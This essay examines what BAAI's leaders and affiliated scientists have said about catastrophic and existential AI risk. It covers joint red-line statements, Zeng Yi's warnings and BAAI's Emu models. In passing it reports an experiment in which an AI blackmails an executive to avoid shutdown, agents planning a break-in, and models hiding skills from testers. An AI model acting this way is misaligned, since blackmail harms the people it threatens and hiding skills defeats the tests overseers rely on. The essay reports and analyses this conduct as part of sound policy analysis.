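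*Deception.* No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can cross the other lines or how likely it is to do so. This is much narrower than Zhang's later demand that AI should never be able to deceive humans, and it would allow a program that bluffs at poker. It is also more useful, because it protects the tests for the other lines. If a model can hide its skill at cyberattacks from testers, a low score on a cyberattack test is weak evidence that it lacks that skill.

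The signatories put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. Proving that a system lacks an ability is difficult, because testers who fail to find it may not have tried the right approach. Developers can gather strong evidence, but nobody yet has anything like a proof for large models.

On the second day of the meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. As a host, FAR.AI had reason to report that the meeting went well, but if its account is right, signing in Beijing was politically safe.

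### Wang's second signature

In September 2024, Wang and Zhang signed another joint statement in Venice. Its central idea is that AI safety is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it, including those who did not pay for it. Each country is therefore tempted to let others pay, and the world as a whole does too little to make AI safe.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposes that countries make emergency agreements for AI disasters and fund research into ways of checking one another's safety claims. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. An international body might later enforce common standards, for instance by making market access depend on them. This is a demanding programme for the head of an institute that builds large models to support, because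 it would let officials stop a release.

The Venice signatories also warned that misuse or loss of control of AI could be catastrophic for all humanity and acknowledged that scientists have not yet developed the means to control advanced systems, according to the Chinese summary in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是"全球公共产品",全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). Wang seldom talks about such dangers in public, so his two signatures are the best evidence that he takes them seriously. He could have signed the Beijing statement as a courtesy, since he had been director for about a month and his chairman, Huang, was signing too. Courtesy is a less likely explanation for his Venice signature, because Huang did not sign that statement.

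### The gaps after Venice

No BAAI leader signed the Shanghai statement of July 2025, which dealt with AI systems that deceive their makers. The guest list may explain this better than a loss of interest at the institute. IDAIS invites a few dozen people at a time, and two Shanghai institutes helped to host this meeting. Zeng Yi, who had signed at all three earlier meetings, did not sign either, but he clearly had not changed his mind, since two months later he publicly supported a new call for red lines.

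It is less certain that a BAAI leader signed the London statement of April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell, along with "numerous" unnamed others, who could include a BAAI leader. Such a signature would be weaker evidence of concern about runaway AI than the Beijing one, because the London statement is mostly about criminals and terrorists. Its signatories expected people with few resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. The text, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the future dangers.

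In 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. The campaign's *Individual Signatories* lists Tang Jie among its first supporters, as founder of the AI company Z.ai. The Statement on Superintelligence, also from 2025, gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement warns of human extinction, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

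The second text would have been awkward for Huang to sign, however worried he was, because he has argued that nobody can halt the evolution of intelligence. If he declined to sign a ban, that would be consistent with this argument and would not be new evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

### Extinction, existential risk and catastrophe

No text with a confirmed BAAI signature contains the word "extinction". The Oxford and Beijing statements come closest, using the broader term "existential". The Venice statement uses "catastrophic", which is weaker than "existential" on its own, but the same sentence adds that all of humanity would suffer.

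The leaders were probably not avoiding the word "extinction", since Zhang warned of human extinction at a state forum less than two weeks after the red lines meeting, in a far more exposed setting than a list of scientists. Organisers have their own reasons for milder language. Those behind the Global Call left extinction out on purpose because they thought mentioning it would lose more support than it gained and that governments could agree on red lines without it.

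The one-sentence 2023 statement names extinction, so its signers cannot later claim that they had only fraud or job losses in mind. That makes it better evidence of what they fear, but it calls for nothing more specific than "priority". The Beijing statement is worded more mildly but makes firmer demands, so it shows more about what its signers want governments to do.

### What signing costs

IDAIS participants write their statements at the meetings, so signers can object to the wording, whereas people who signed the pause letter online could not change it. An IDAIS signature is therefore better evidence that the signer found the exact wording acceptable, though each phrase may still be a compromise. Repeated signatures add less evidence than they seem to, because after signing in Beijing, Zhang and Wang would have needed a reason to refuse the Venice statement, which built on the same red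 lines.

Signing lets critics quote the red lines back at BAAI whenever it releases a model, and it may make a scientist look foolish to colleagues who think existential risk is science fiction. It also has benefits, such as being associated with Turing Award winners. BAAI cited its part in international safety dialogues when it protested against the American trade blacklist in March 2025, but its leaders had signed well before then, so they cannot have been preparing a defence against that particular decision.

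None of these texts requires BAAI to do anything. Their requests are addressed to governments and to "developers" in general, with no deadline for signatories and no penalty for ignoring them. Wang signed as BAAI's director, but his signature in Venice did not require the institute to change its budget.

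## Scientists who held a BAAI post alongside another job

Zeng Yi, Tang Jie and Yang Yaodong have each held a post at BAAI while working mainly elsewhere. Zeng has given his warnings in more prominent settings than any of BAAI's own leaders. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and he discussed the danger with a US senator in 2026. He once ran a research centre at BAAI, so readers can easily mistake his views for the academy's.

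### Three posts and their dates

Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A biography from his 2018–2020 fellowship at the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, also lists him as director of BAAI's Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance. GESDA, a science foundation in Geneva, calls it the Research Center on AI Ethics and Safety. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge describes him as founding director of a BAAI centre for "AI Ethics and Sustainable Development". These are probably three names for one centre.

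The firmest date for Zeng's BAAI post is 19 November 2020, when he put both BAAI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences on the title slide of a talk, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (2020). It is unclear when he left. In June 2023 he listed five posts under an essay, none of them at BAAI, and Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi ZENG* (2025) doesn't mention a BAAI post either. People sometimes leave minor posts off such lists, so he may not have resigned by then, but he was no longer presenting himself as a BAAI scientist.

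Tang was BAAI's vice director of academics in 2021 and a professor at Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*. He led the academy's work on the Wu Dao models, and he and his team created the company Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad. The end date of his BAAI post is unclear.

Yang is an assistant professor at Peking University. The Berggruen Institute's profile *Yaodong Yang*, from his 2024–2025 fellowship, also lists him as BAAI's "Chief Scientist for LLM Safety" (LLM means large language model). The Singapore Conference on AI's December 2023 profile, *Yaodong YANG*, lists only his university job, so BAAI probably appointed him in 2024 or shortly before.

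### Zeng's reasons for a pause

In May 2023 Zeng told Shen why he had signed the letter in favor of a six-month pause. He said that generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that companies were all building large models but few explained how they would prevent harm. He thought even six months of preparation would be better than none.

He warned about false information that destroys trust and about people who hand responsibility to a tool that cannot bear it. He did not mention extinction. He said chatbots only seem intelligent, because they have no concept of "I" and so cannot put themselves in another person's place. Someone who tells a chatbot they are unhappy may get a sympathetic reply, but in his view the system has only linked one piece of text to another.

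### Extinction with and without superintelligence

The following month Zeng did write about extinction, in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs. He wrote that in the long term a superintelligence might view humans as ants, and that many people believe it would compete with humans for resources. But he thought the short-term danger, which does not require superintelligence, was more urgent. He wrote that current AI does not know what a human being is, or what life and death are, so it can make a deadly mistake without recognising it, and people may notice too late. He added that it may also exploit human weaknesses, such as by worsening hostility and prejudice between groups.

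How much harm such a system can do depends on what people connect it to. A program that doesn't know what death is can do little damage if a person reads its output before acting on it, but it could kill a great many people if it controlled weapons. Zeng's claim that AI lacks real understanding has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents planned their own break-in at Hugging Face. But his warning doesn't depend on that claim, because a system that gives no weight to human lives is dangerous whether or not it understands what they are.

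Zeng made both arguments to the Security Council on 18 July 2023, at its first debate on AI. *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), his text of the briefing, says there is a short-term risk of extinction because people have not found a way to protect themselves from AI's use of human weakness. It says there is also a long-term risk because nobody has given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and says doing so may take decades. Zeng asked the Council to consider a working group on AI and said humans should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons.

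Later summaries each leave out part of Zeng's argument. The United Nations press summary attributes both the near-term and the long-term risk to human weakness and omits Zeng's point about the missing reasons. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, by MIRI, an American non-profit that opposes building superintelligence, keeps that point but cuts the sentences about human weakness, so its readers learn that Zeng sees a short-term risk of extinction but not why.

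MIRI also quotes Zeng's ant comparison from an interview it dates to March 2024, in which he says a superintelligence "will" see humans as ants. The June 2023 essay contains nearly the same sentences, but with "may" instead of "will".

### What the ants assume about motives

Zeng's long-term argument assumes less about machines than Huang's 2021 paper did. It requires only that a machine have no reason to take care of people, not that it be conscious, rebellious or hostile.

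That alone would not make it dangerous, because a machine could ignore people and leave them unharmed. The argument also depends on the machine's activities hurting people unless it takes care to avoid that. Builders who pour a foundation kill the ants underneath without wishing them ill. But ants as a whole are doing well, so the comparison supports a risk of incidental harm much better than a risk of extinction. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, made a stronger comparison when he and Zeng appeared together in April 2026, pointing to the species that people have wiped out by destroying their habitat. Even then, the outcome depends on the machine's goals and how much land, energy and material it needs to achieve them.

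Zeng later added a moral to the image. At the April event, Senator Bernie Sanders read out a passage in which Zeng asks why a superintelligence should be kind to humans if humans cannot be kind to other forms of life, and concludes that the main obstacle to coexistence lies in humans. Zeng replied that he says this in most of his talks, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

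This version assumes that a machine would model its behaviour on that of humans. Zeng defended that assumption by calling AI "a mirror". His colleagues at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), where he is dean, had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a counterpart for each in human society. He concluded that AI learns its bad behaviour from human data. The finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers name these threats with words for human conduct, such as deception, and so would find human counterparts wherever the behaviour came from.

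The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, also on the panel, described an experiment in which an AI system due to be shut down at 5 p.m. found evidence in company email that the executive responsible was having an affair, and threatened to expose him. Zeng took this as an example of AI exploiting human weaknesses, a behavior he said it had learned from human data. Tegmark offered it as support for an older prediction, which Bostrom shares, that a capable system with almost any goal will resist shutdown. Both may be right, but if Tegmark is, kinder people and cleaner data would not remove the danger.

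Zeng's two ideas about motives are also in tension, because his warning relies on AI lacking reasons to protect people and his hope relies on AI copying human conduct. If AI absorbs human conduct from its data, it absorbs kindness along with cruelty, and people have already given it some reasons to protect them, however unreliable. If a superintelligence will have thoughts that humans cannot follow, there is little reason to expect it to copy them.

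### A machine with morals of its own

In February 2026 Zeng discussed superintelligence with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. According to the English excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he described AGI as a tool near or at human level, but superintelligence as a "life-like entity" that would develop its own consciousness. He said even a small difference between its goals and human values could become catastrophic, because its abilities would amplify the difference.

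Zeng expected *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, today's main method of teaching values to AI, to fail at that point. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The usual objection is that raters cannot judge work they don't understand, and may reward a plan that only looks good. He wanted a superintelligence to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself instead of following rules from outside.

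That would replace one problem with another, because people who cannot follow a machine's reasoning cannot check its morals before they trust it. Even a perfectly altruistic machine might not favour humans. If it cared about every animal, as Zeng wishes people did, it might decide that other animals needed protection from us.

In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues distinguish "constructive" thinking, which trusts that humans and AI can live in harmony, from "preventive" thinking, which starts from distrust. They want red lines that hold even when a machine's inner values fail. They criticise the five Beijing red lines as "somewhat ad hoc" and lacking in theory, although Zeng had signed them.

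Their framework rates a disaster by the share of humanity it affects, how badly it harms those people and how long recovery takes. An existential disaster scores the maximum on all three. They consider only disasters that AI directly causes, so they leave out scenarios such as a country launching nuclear strikes because it fears a rival's AI. This keeps the theory tidy but omits one of the more believable ways an AI race could end in catastrophe, and Zeng himself warned in February against letting AI development become an "arms race".

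He ended the *People's Daily* interview by saying it was better to slow down a little than to risk something irreversible. So a Chinese scientist could recommend slowing down in the Party's own newspaper, at least on superintelligence and before that summer's break-ins. This makes political caution a somewhat weaker explanation for Huang's and Wang's silence about a slowdown.

### Sanders, Gödel and the limits of proof

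The panel with Sanders took place on the evening of 29 April 2026, Washington time (early on 30 April in Beijing). Critics accused the senator of naivety about China. Zeng had given Chinese readers much the same advice to slow down in February, which counts against any suspicion that he was urging Americans to slow down so that China could catch up.

Sanders asked whether scientists exaggerate when they put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. Tegmark thought the true risk was much higher than 20%, and Krueger put it above 50% if nobody acts. Zeng agreed that the danger was real but gave no number. He said there was no scientific evidence of a way to keep superintelligence safe enough. He also spoke of having joined the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, so he very probably signed it.

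He thought people could lose control either by handing decisions to AI or by failing to see whether, when and how they should step in, since the systems work too fast and their behaviour is hard to interpret.

Zeng then cited Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing for the view that provably 100% safe AI may be impossible, which he called "a scientific fact". Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop, so no general test can sort all possible programs into safe and unsafe, if "safe" describes what a program does. But the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and engineers do prove things about some small, carefully designed ones. Large neural networks are hard to prove safe mainly because nobody understands them well enough or can define exactly what "safe" means in the world at large. Zeng's practical advice,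 to make systems as safe as possible before making them stronger, is sensible even without the mathematical argument.

Zeng disagreed with Krueger about where AI is heading. Krueger expected a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to destroy humanity, as people have destroyed other species. Zeng thought people could become more humane and teach a "super altruistic" AI to live with them and other animals. He held this hope before he gave his warnings at the UN and in Washington. His 2020 slides, which carried BAAI's name, listed "Harmonious AI" for "optimizing symbiosis" among the possible visions for the field.

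### Tang's ambitions and Yang's engineering problem

Tang does not seem to have given a comparable warning in his own words. He has signed two joint calls for red lines, but those texts give the signatories' shared reasoning. In the Tsinghua article he hoped the next generation of models would write "as well as, if not better, than humans". In *GLM*, a set of slides (Tang, 2024), he worried that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown Chinese research on large models to be a generation behind, and he matched his team's models with OpenAI's, product by product. In January 2026 he gave a keynote as Zhipu's founder at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that the company and Tsinghua hosted (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

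Yang is closer to Zeng on the danger but writes about it much more drily. In *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, a Chinese survey with Yang as last author, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024) write that the risks of failed alignment grow as AI systems become more capable. They quote the 2023 sentence about extinction as the concern of several hundred experts and public figures, but do not assert it themselves.

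Yang and his co-authors want systems to be robust, interpretable, controllable and ethical. They divide the work into "forward" alignment, which trains a system to have the right aims, and "backward" alignment, which checks the result and governs its use. They treat misalignment as a technical failure that researchers can study and reduce in existing models. Zeng worries about an entity with thoughts of its own, and doubts that one of the field's standard training methods would work on it.

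### Whose statements are they?

None of Zeng's best-known warnings is a BAAI statement, because the academy did not issue them. A scientist's own remark can still count as a BAAI officer's view if he was speaking in that role.

| Date | Statement | Affiliation or title given | BAAI's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | BAAI and its partners | Yes |
| November 2020 | Zeng's talk on ethical AI | Chinese Academy of Sciences and BAAI | An affiliated scientist's view |
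| 2021 | Tang on Wu Dao | Tsinghua and BAAI | A BAAI officer's view, but no warning |
| May to July 2023 | Zeng on the pause and extinction | Chinese Academy of Sciences | No |
| 2024 | Yang and co-authors on alignment | Peking University | No |
| January 2026 | Tang's keynote | Zhipu | No |
| February 2026 | Zeng in *People's Daily* | Chinese Academy of Sciences | No |
| April 2026 | Zeng with Sanders | Beijing-AISI | No |

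The most famous case is Zeng's speech to the UN Security Council. The official record, *9381st meeting* (2023), shows that the Council invited him as a member of the Institute of Automation and that he began by saying he would give his "personal view". China's ambassador attended for the government. Zeng therefore spoke for neither BAAI nor the Chinese state, though his employer is a state body.

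Since 2024, the most likely source of confusion has been the similar English names of Beijing-AISI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which are separate institutions. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists Zeng as a contributor from Beijing-AISI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Bu Yuyan as a contributor from BAAI.

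The Beijing AI Principles are the only place where BAAI clearly adopted Zeng's concern about superintelligence. Zeng was their lead drafter, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), and BAAI published them under its own name. BAAI also chose him to run its ethics centre. Those choices are evidence that its leaders took such questions seriously around 2019 and 2020, but they do not make BAAI responsible for what he said years later from another institute.

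Excluding Zeng from BAAI's leaders removes the academy's warning at the United Nations and its only known link to a signature on the 2023 extinction statement. Huang's 2021 paper and Zhang's remarks about extinction still suggest that the academy's leaders are worried, but they look less like campaigners and have said less than Zeng about why a machine would or would not protect people. BAAI's record of safety research also looks thinner. Logogram writes that BAAI has not been a major producer of AI safety work, and Zeng's benchmark of 94 threats does not add to BAAI's record because it comes from Beijing-AISI.

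## Warning about large models while building them

BAAI is better known for building large models than for safety research, and its leaders warn about a technology that their own institute develops. Heads of American laboratories do the same. Sam Altman, for example, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI while running OpenAI. Whether BAAI's leaders are inconsistent depends on how powerful the institute's models are and what the leaders expect to achieve by building them.

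### From Wu Dao to world models

At its conference in June 2021, BAAI released Wu Dao 2.0, a model for text and images. It had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. That count made it look more advanced than it was, because Wu Dao was a *mixture of experts*, a network that sends each piece of input through only a few of its parts, so most of the parameters were not used for any given word. Still, Huang and six co-authors warned of catastrophe after an intelligence explosion in the same year that the institute he ran announced one of the world's largest models.

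BAAI has since released many smaller models that anyone can download. By June 2026, its more than 200 open models had been downloaded over a billion times, according to 雷峰网's *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026) ("The 2026 BAAI conference opens"). Some could hardly hurt anyone, such as the BGE models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that search software can compare passages. The download total shows that programmers find BAAI's work useful, but it doesn't measure how powerful the models are.

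The Emu series matters more for AGI. BAAI's researchers published the first Emu paper in July 2023, Emu3 in September 2024 and Emu3.5 in October 2025. *Nature* published their paper on Emu3 in January 2026 according to 雷峰网, or in February according to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, an English version of an interview with Huang. The *China Securities Journal* says the *Nature* paper was about Emu3.5, but Huang said his colleagues did the work in 2024 with the first version of Emu3.

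At the June 2026 conference, BAAI presented Physis-v0.1, a world model that compresses video, depth measurements and touch into one description of a physical state. It also released AREX, an agent that surveys the literature, designs experiments, checks results and writes papers. The 2021 paper placed the critical point in AI's development at the moment computers can design intelligence by themselves. BAAI presents AREX as an aid to basic science, not as a designer of AI, but many of the same skills would be useful for both.

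### One task for text, images and video

A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. In *Emu* (2023), BAAI's researchers extended this method to images, so one model could produce text or images. The model in *Emu3* (2024) learns by next-token prediction alone.

A separate network, the *tokenizer*, turns each image into a sequence of tokens. It divides the image into small patches and replaces each with an entry from a list of 32,768 visual codes. An image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 4,096 codes, one for each patch of 8 by 8 pixels. Four video frames of that size also take 4,096 codes, because the tokenizer compresses time by a factor of four. The main model treats these codes as extra words, which bring its vocabulary to 184,622 tokens.

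Training then reduces a single quantity:

*L* = −Σ *w*ₜ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and P is the probability the model gave it based on the earlier tokens. The sum is small when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next. The weight *w*ₜ is 1 for text tokens and 0.5 for visual tokens. Without this weighting, images would dominate the training, because one image has thousands of tokens and its caption has perhaps a few dozen.

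The order of the tokens determines which skill the model learns. It learns to draw what a caption describes if the caption comes before the image, and to describe the image if the caption comes after. It learns to continue a video from a sequence of frames. BAAI also added robot actions to the sequence, and Huang said the resulting model did as well as specialised ones on CALVIN, a test of long chains of manipulation tasks. Adding actions matters for the danger as well as the promise, because a machine can carry out the actions that a model predicts.

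BAAI's *Emu3.5* (2025) used the same method on about 13 trillion tokens. Much of the material came from 63 million videos, roughly 790 years of footage, with transcripts of the speech placed between the frames. The team kept about one frame every four seconds and needed only a quarter as many tokens per image.

| | Emu3 | Emu3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2024 | October 2025 |
| Parameters | 8 billion | 34.1 billion |
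| Visual codes to choose from | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Tokens for a 512 × 512 image | 4,096 | about 1,024 |
| Longest sequence | 131,072 tokens | 32,768 tokens |

At that image size, Emu3's longest sequence holds about five seconds of ordinary video. Emu3.5's longest sequence is a quarter as long but can span about two minutes, because the frames are further apart in time. A model given two minutes of a cooking lesson has a chance to learn which step leads to which result.

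This is why BAAI sees the method as a path to AGI. Huang argues that all any intelligent system does is use the past to infer the future, so a method that can predict any kind of data should be able to produce general intelligence. He wants to extend it to measurements of atoms and molecules because he thinks language data has reached its limit but data from the wider world has not. The Emu3.5 team offers some support for this view. As they added computing power, the model's prediction errors kept falling, even on kinds of task its training data did not cover.

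The weak point is the assumption that a model that can predict data understands what produced it. Wang Zhongyuan said in June 2026 that a video model can show a pig flying, because it learned partly from science-fiction films and nobody trained it to respect physics. A model that predicts videos well has learned the patterns in videos, which only partly match how the world works. More data from sensors and experiments would narrow the difference.

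BAAI also uses methods other than next-token prediction, which Huang claims is the only universal route. The main rival, *diffusion*, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Emu3.5 uses a diffusion model to fill in the video between its key frames, and a technique adapted from diffusion to produce images about 20 times faster. Wang, BAAI's director, sounds less certain than Huang, its chairman, that anyone has found the right route. He told the *China Securities Journal* that researchers had not yet converged on one technical route to world models, and he described Physis as an attempt at a new one.

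### Close to the frontier in pictures only

Emu3 was about a year behind the best image generators when BAAI published it. Judges who rated pictures made from 100 prompts placed Emu3 above the open model SDXL and level with OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which was then about a year old. On GenEval, which tests whether a picture shows the requested objects in the right colours and positions, Emu3 scored 0.66 and DALL-E 3 scored 0.67, both with rewritten prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.74 without rewritten prompts.

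A year later, in 2025, BAAI had almost caught up with the frontier in making and editing images. The Emu3.5 team reported results comparable to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which Google had released two months earlier, and better results on tasks that mix text and images.

The academy's leaders worry more about other abilities. Zhang fears agents that plan and act by themselves, and the red lines he signed cover cyberattacks and weapons. The Emu3.5 team tested the model on pictures, illustrated stories, visual instructions, simulated exploration and robot manipulation. None of these tests covers programming or long independent work on a computer, where the big companies' models are much further ahead.

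BAAI has also relied on those companies' models. Its researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4V to write about a million image captions, then trained their own captioning model on them to label the rest of Emu3's images. This reliance suggests that BAAI was probably behind OpenAI, at least in image captioning.

### Huang's case for building first

Huang defended building models before understanding them in his 2026 interview about Emu3 with *The Intellectual*. He said AGI, in the sense of a system that can perform a wide variety of tasks as people do, had already been realised "to a certain extent". If AGI requires self-awareness, he thought nobody had achieved it yet, or at least that the question was open. He was therefore not claiming that anyone had built the conscious machine that the 2021 paper warned about.

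The interviewer pressed Huang on whether anyone can call a system generally intelligent without being able to explain it. Huang called the demand for an explanation "a typical bookish mindset" and pointed to the Wright brothers, who flew before aerodynamics was mature. He said principles are useful but should not be a precondition, and that a laboratory that waited for a complete theory might not build AI even in 300 years. He said "the priority now is engineering and scaling", and that later researchers would uncover the science.

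The example of the Wright brothers only partly supports his argument. They lacked a mature theory, but they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of many wing shapes before attempting powered flight. Early aeroplanes also endangered few people besides those on board, so engineers could learn from crashes. AI developers can likewise learn from failures that stay small, but the 2021 paper was about a failure that would not stay small.

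Huang also compared training large models to the evolution of life. He said that before 2018, designers controlled every piece of a system's logic "almost like gods", whereas now intelligence emerges from data. As BAAI enlarged its models, he said, they began to predict physical events. He presented this as good news, and it may be, but it also means that developers may not know what a model can do until they have trained it.

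Huang added that any finite set of measurements shows only a small part of intelligence. He was talking about tracking progress, but the same is true of safety tests, and it fits the doubts raised in the 2021 paper about what early testing can show. Neither the interviewer nor Huang brought up danger.

### A danger in 2021, no obstacle in 2026

The first source of danger in the 2021 paper was models that nobody can explain. Huang and his co-authors placed interpretability work in the research stage, before anyone applied AGI, and described it as part of the foundation for formal guarantees of AGI's security.

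On one reading, the interview contradicts this. If AGI already exists to some extent and explaining it is a job for future researchers, then developers have reached the application stage without first doing what Huang and his co-authors asked of them. Scaling makes this worse because larger models are usually harder to explain and can do more damage. Leaving the explanations until later would therefore widen the gap that he and his co-authors had called a risk.

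On the other reading, Huang was answering a different question, since a theory may be unnecessary for building a model but still necessary for trusting it with a hospital or a power station. Interpretability researchers also need a model to study. The 2021 paper didn't call for a halt to building AGI, and some of its remedies, such as a separate monitor that interrupts bad actions, can work on a model that nobody understands. It also defined AGI partly by consciousness, whereas Huang used a looser definition when he said AGI had arrived.

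The two texts do not strictly contradict each other, but their priorities conflict. Huang could reconcile them by naming a point at which building must wait for understanding, such as before a model is allowed to improve itself. Neither the interview nor the 2021 paper includes such a threshold.

Huang told the interviewer that he used to put principles first and had eventually "liberated" himself from that view. He had probably done so before he put his name to the 2021 paper, because he was already defending engineering before theory in 2017. It is more likely that he held both ideas at once, or that his co-authors wrote the passages on interpretability, than that he later retreated from the paper.

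### Would others build it anyway?

Someone who expects AGI to arrive whatever BAAI does can warn about it and build it without contradicting themselves. Huang comes close to this position. In 2018 he claimed that nobody can halt the evolution of intelligence. If he is right, BAAI would achieve little by stopping its own work.

If BAAI succeeds in the role he describes, it brings AGI closer, and its leaders cannot also claim that its work makes no difference. In the 2025 interview summarised by Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab, he said BAAI's task was innovation from "0 to 1", including work that companies are reluctant to do. In 2026 he said that companies do not like to invest heavily in an unproven technical route, but that once BAAI proves one works, they "will naturally follow" and spend much larger amounts on it.

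BAAI's work may make little difference in practice, since another laboratory would probably have made the approach work somewhat later. The *Emu3* paper cites Chameleon, an earlier Meta model that also put text and images into one stream of tokens, though it scored only 0.39 on GenEval. The *Beijing Daily* reported in June 2026 that Google and Nvidia had invested heavily in world models.

BAAI affects others through its software and people as well as its research papers. BAAI and its partners develop FlagOS, software that lets developers run many models on 32 kinds of chip from 18 makers without adapting each model to each chip. This makes large models cheaper to run in China, including models that BAAI did not build and whose owners may care less about safety. BAAI has also shared people with the company Zhipu, including Tang Jie, who led the work on Wu Dao.

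Another problem with the argument is that every laboratory can use it. Suppose five laboratories would all prefer that everyone stopped, but each expects the other four to continue. Each will then keep building, and each will be right about the others. To stop, they need an agreement they can verify, which the joint statements signed by BAAI's leaders called for. Anyone who makes this argument therefore has a strong reason to support such agreements, as Huang, Zhang and Wang have all done.

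Huang also gives another reason for building large models. In 2025 he asked who would recognise Beijing as an international centre of innovation if BAAI only did what others had already done. That is a reason to be first, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that BAAI merely builds what others would build anyway.

### Capable models and safety research

Another possible defence is that researchers need powerful models to learn how to make them safe. Huang said in 2026 that people can study the laws of AI only after AI systems exist. He was talking about science in general, but the same reasoning applies to safety. Zhang made a related point in 2023 when he said that smarter models can be safer. Neither seems to have said that BAAI builds its models for the sake of safety.

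The defence is partly right, because researchers cannot learn how a model hides a dangerous skill by studying a model without that skill. But they do not have to build the model themselves, since Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of capable language models. The defence works for BAAI only if the institute does a good deal of safety research with the models it builds.

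The most direct test would be to compare the share of its research budget that BAAI spends on safety with the one-third that Zhang and other signatories asked of developers. That would require BAAI's safety spending and total research budget for the same year. The 340 million yuan that Beijing provided in 2018 and 2019 was for the whole institute, so it does not show how much went to safety.

Critics find BAAI's safety research thin. Logogram writes that Huang's preference for building stronger defences does not seem to match how BAAI allocates its resources. By contrast, Logogram counts the Shanghai AI Laboratory among the most active organisations in Chinese safety research.

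Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an earlier survey, gives similar evidence. It covered Chinese papers on the safety of frontier models from April 2023 to May 2024, and identified 11 key research groups by looking for people listed among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three of those papers. The groups that Concordia AI names in its review of this research belong to universities, Microsoft, ByteDance and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among others, but not to BAAI. Concordia AI had co-hosted BAAI's safety forum in 2023, so it had no obvious reason to overlook the institute.

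The method may undercount BAAI because many of its scientists also work elsewhere. Concordia AI lists Yang Yaodong's papers under Peking University, although he also became BAAI's chief scientist for the safety of language models, probably in 2024. Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* includes Safe RLHF among his team's achievements. This technique uses one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. Training then makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm below a set limit. Safe RLHF is a contribution to safety, but Yang's team published it in 2023, probably before BAAI appointed him.

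BAAI has recently done more safety work of its own. In May 2026 it launched FlagSafe, a safety platform for large models, with several universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026), the platform brings together projects on attacking models to find their weaknesses, defending them, and studying how they work internally. The last is the interpretability research that the 2021 paper called for. But FlagSafe may mostly collect existing projects rather than add new research, and the short launch notice does not show how much of the work is BAAI's.

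The harmful-protein agent that BAAI released the next month is a clearer counter-example because it directly addresses one of the red lines. It acts as an attacker, trying to extract dangerous biological knowledge or protein designs from other AI agents so that developers can fix the weaknesses before a real attacker finds them. Both releases came two years after Concordia AI's survey, so the criticism may be partly out of date.

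Safety also had a small place in how BAAI presented itself to the government. Premier Li Qiang and the head of China's economic planning agency made separate visits to AI laboratories around the annual political meetings in spring 2024. In the public materials about the visits, Concordia AI found only a brief reference to AI safety, on a slide BAAI had prepared for the premier.

### Weighing the benefits

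Huang, who hopes AGI will be the guardian of human civilisation, argues more clearly than BAAI's other leaders that the benefits justify going ahead. BAAI can also point to more immediate benefits. 雷峰网 reports that BAAI's brain-signal model helped scientists with a study of memory and sleep published in *Science*. Another model predicts the shapes of flexible proteins that matter in diseases of the nervous system. Wang said that BAAI's agent for reading heart scans diagnoses as accurately as the top specialists at the Beijing hospital that helped develop it.

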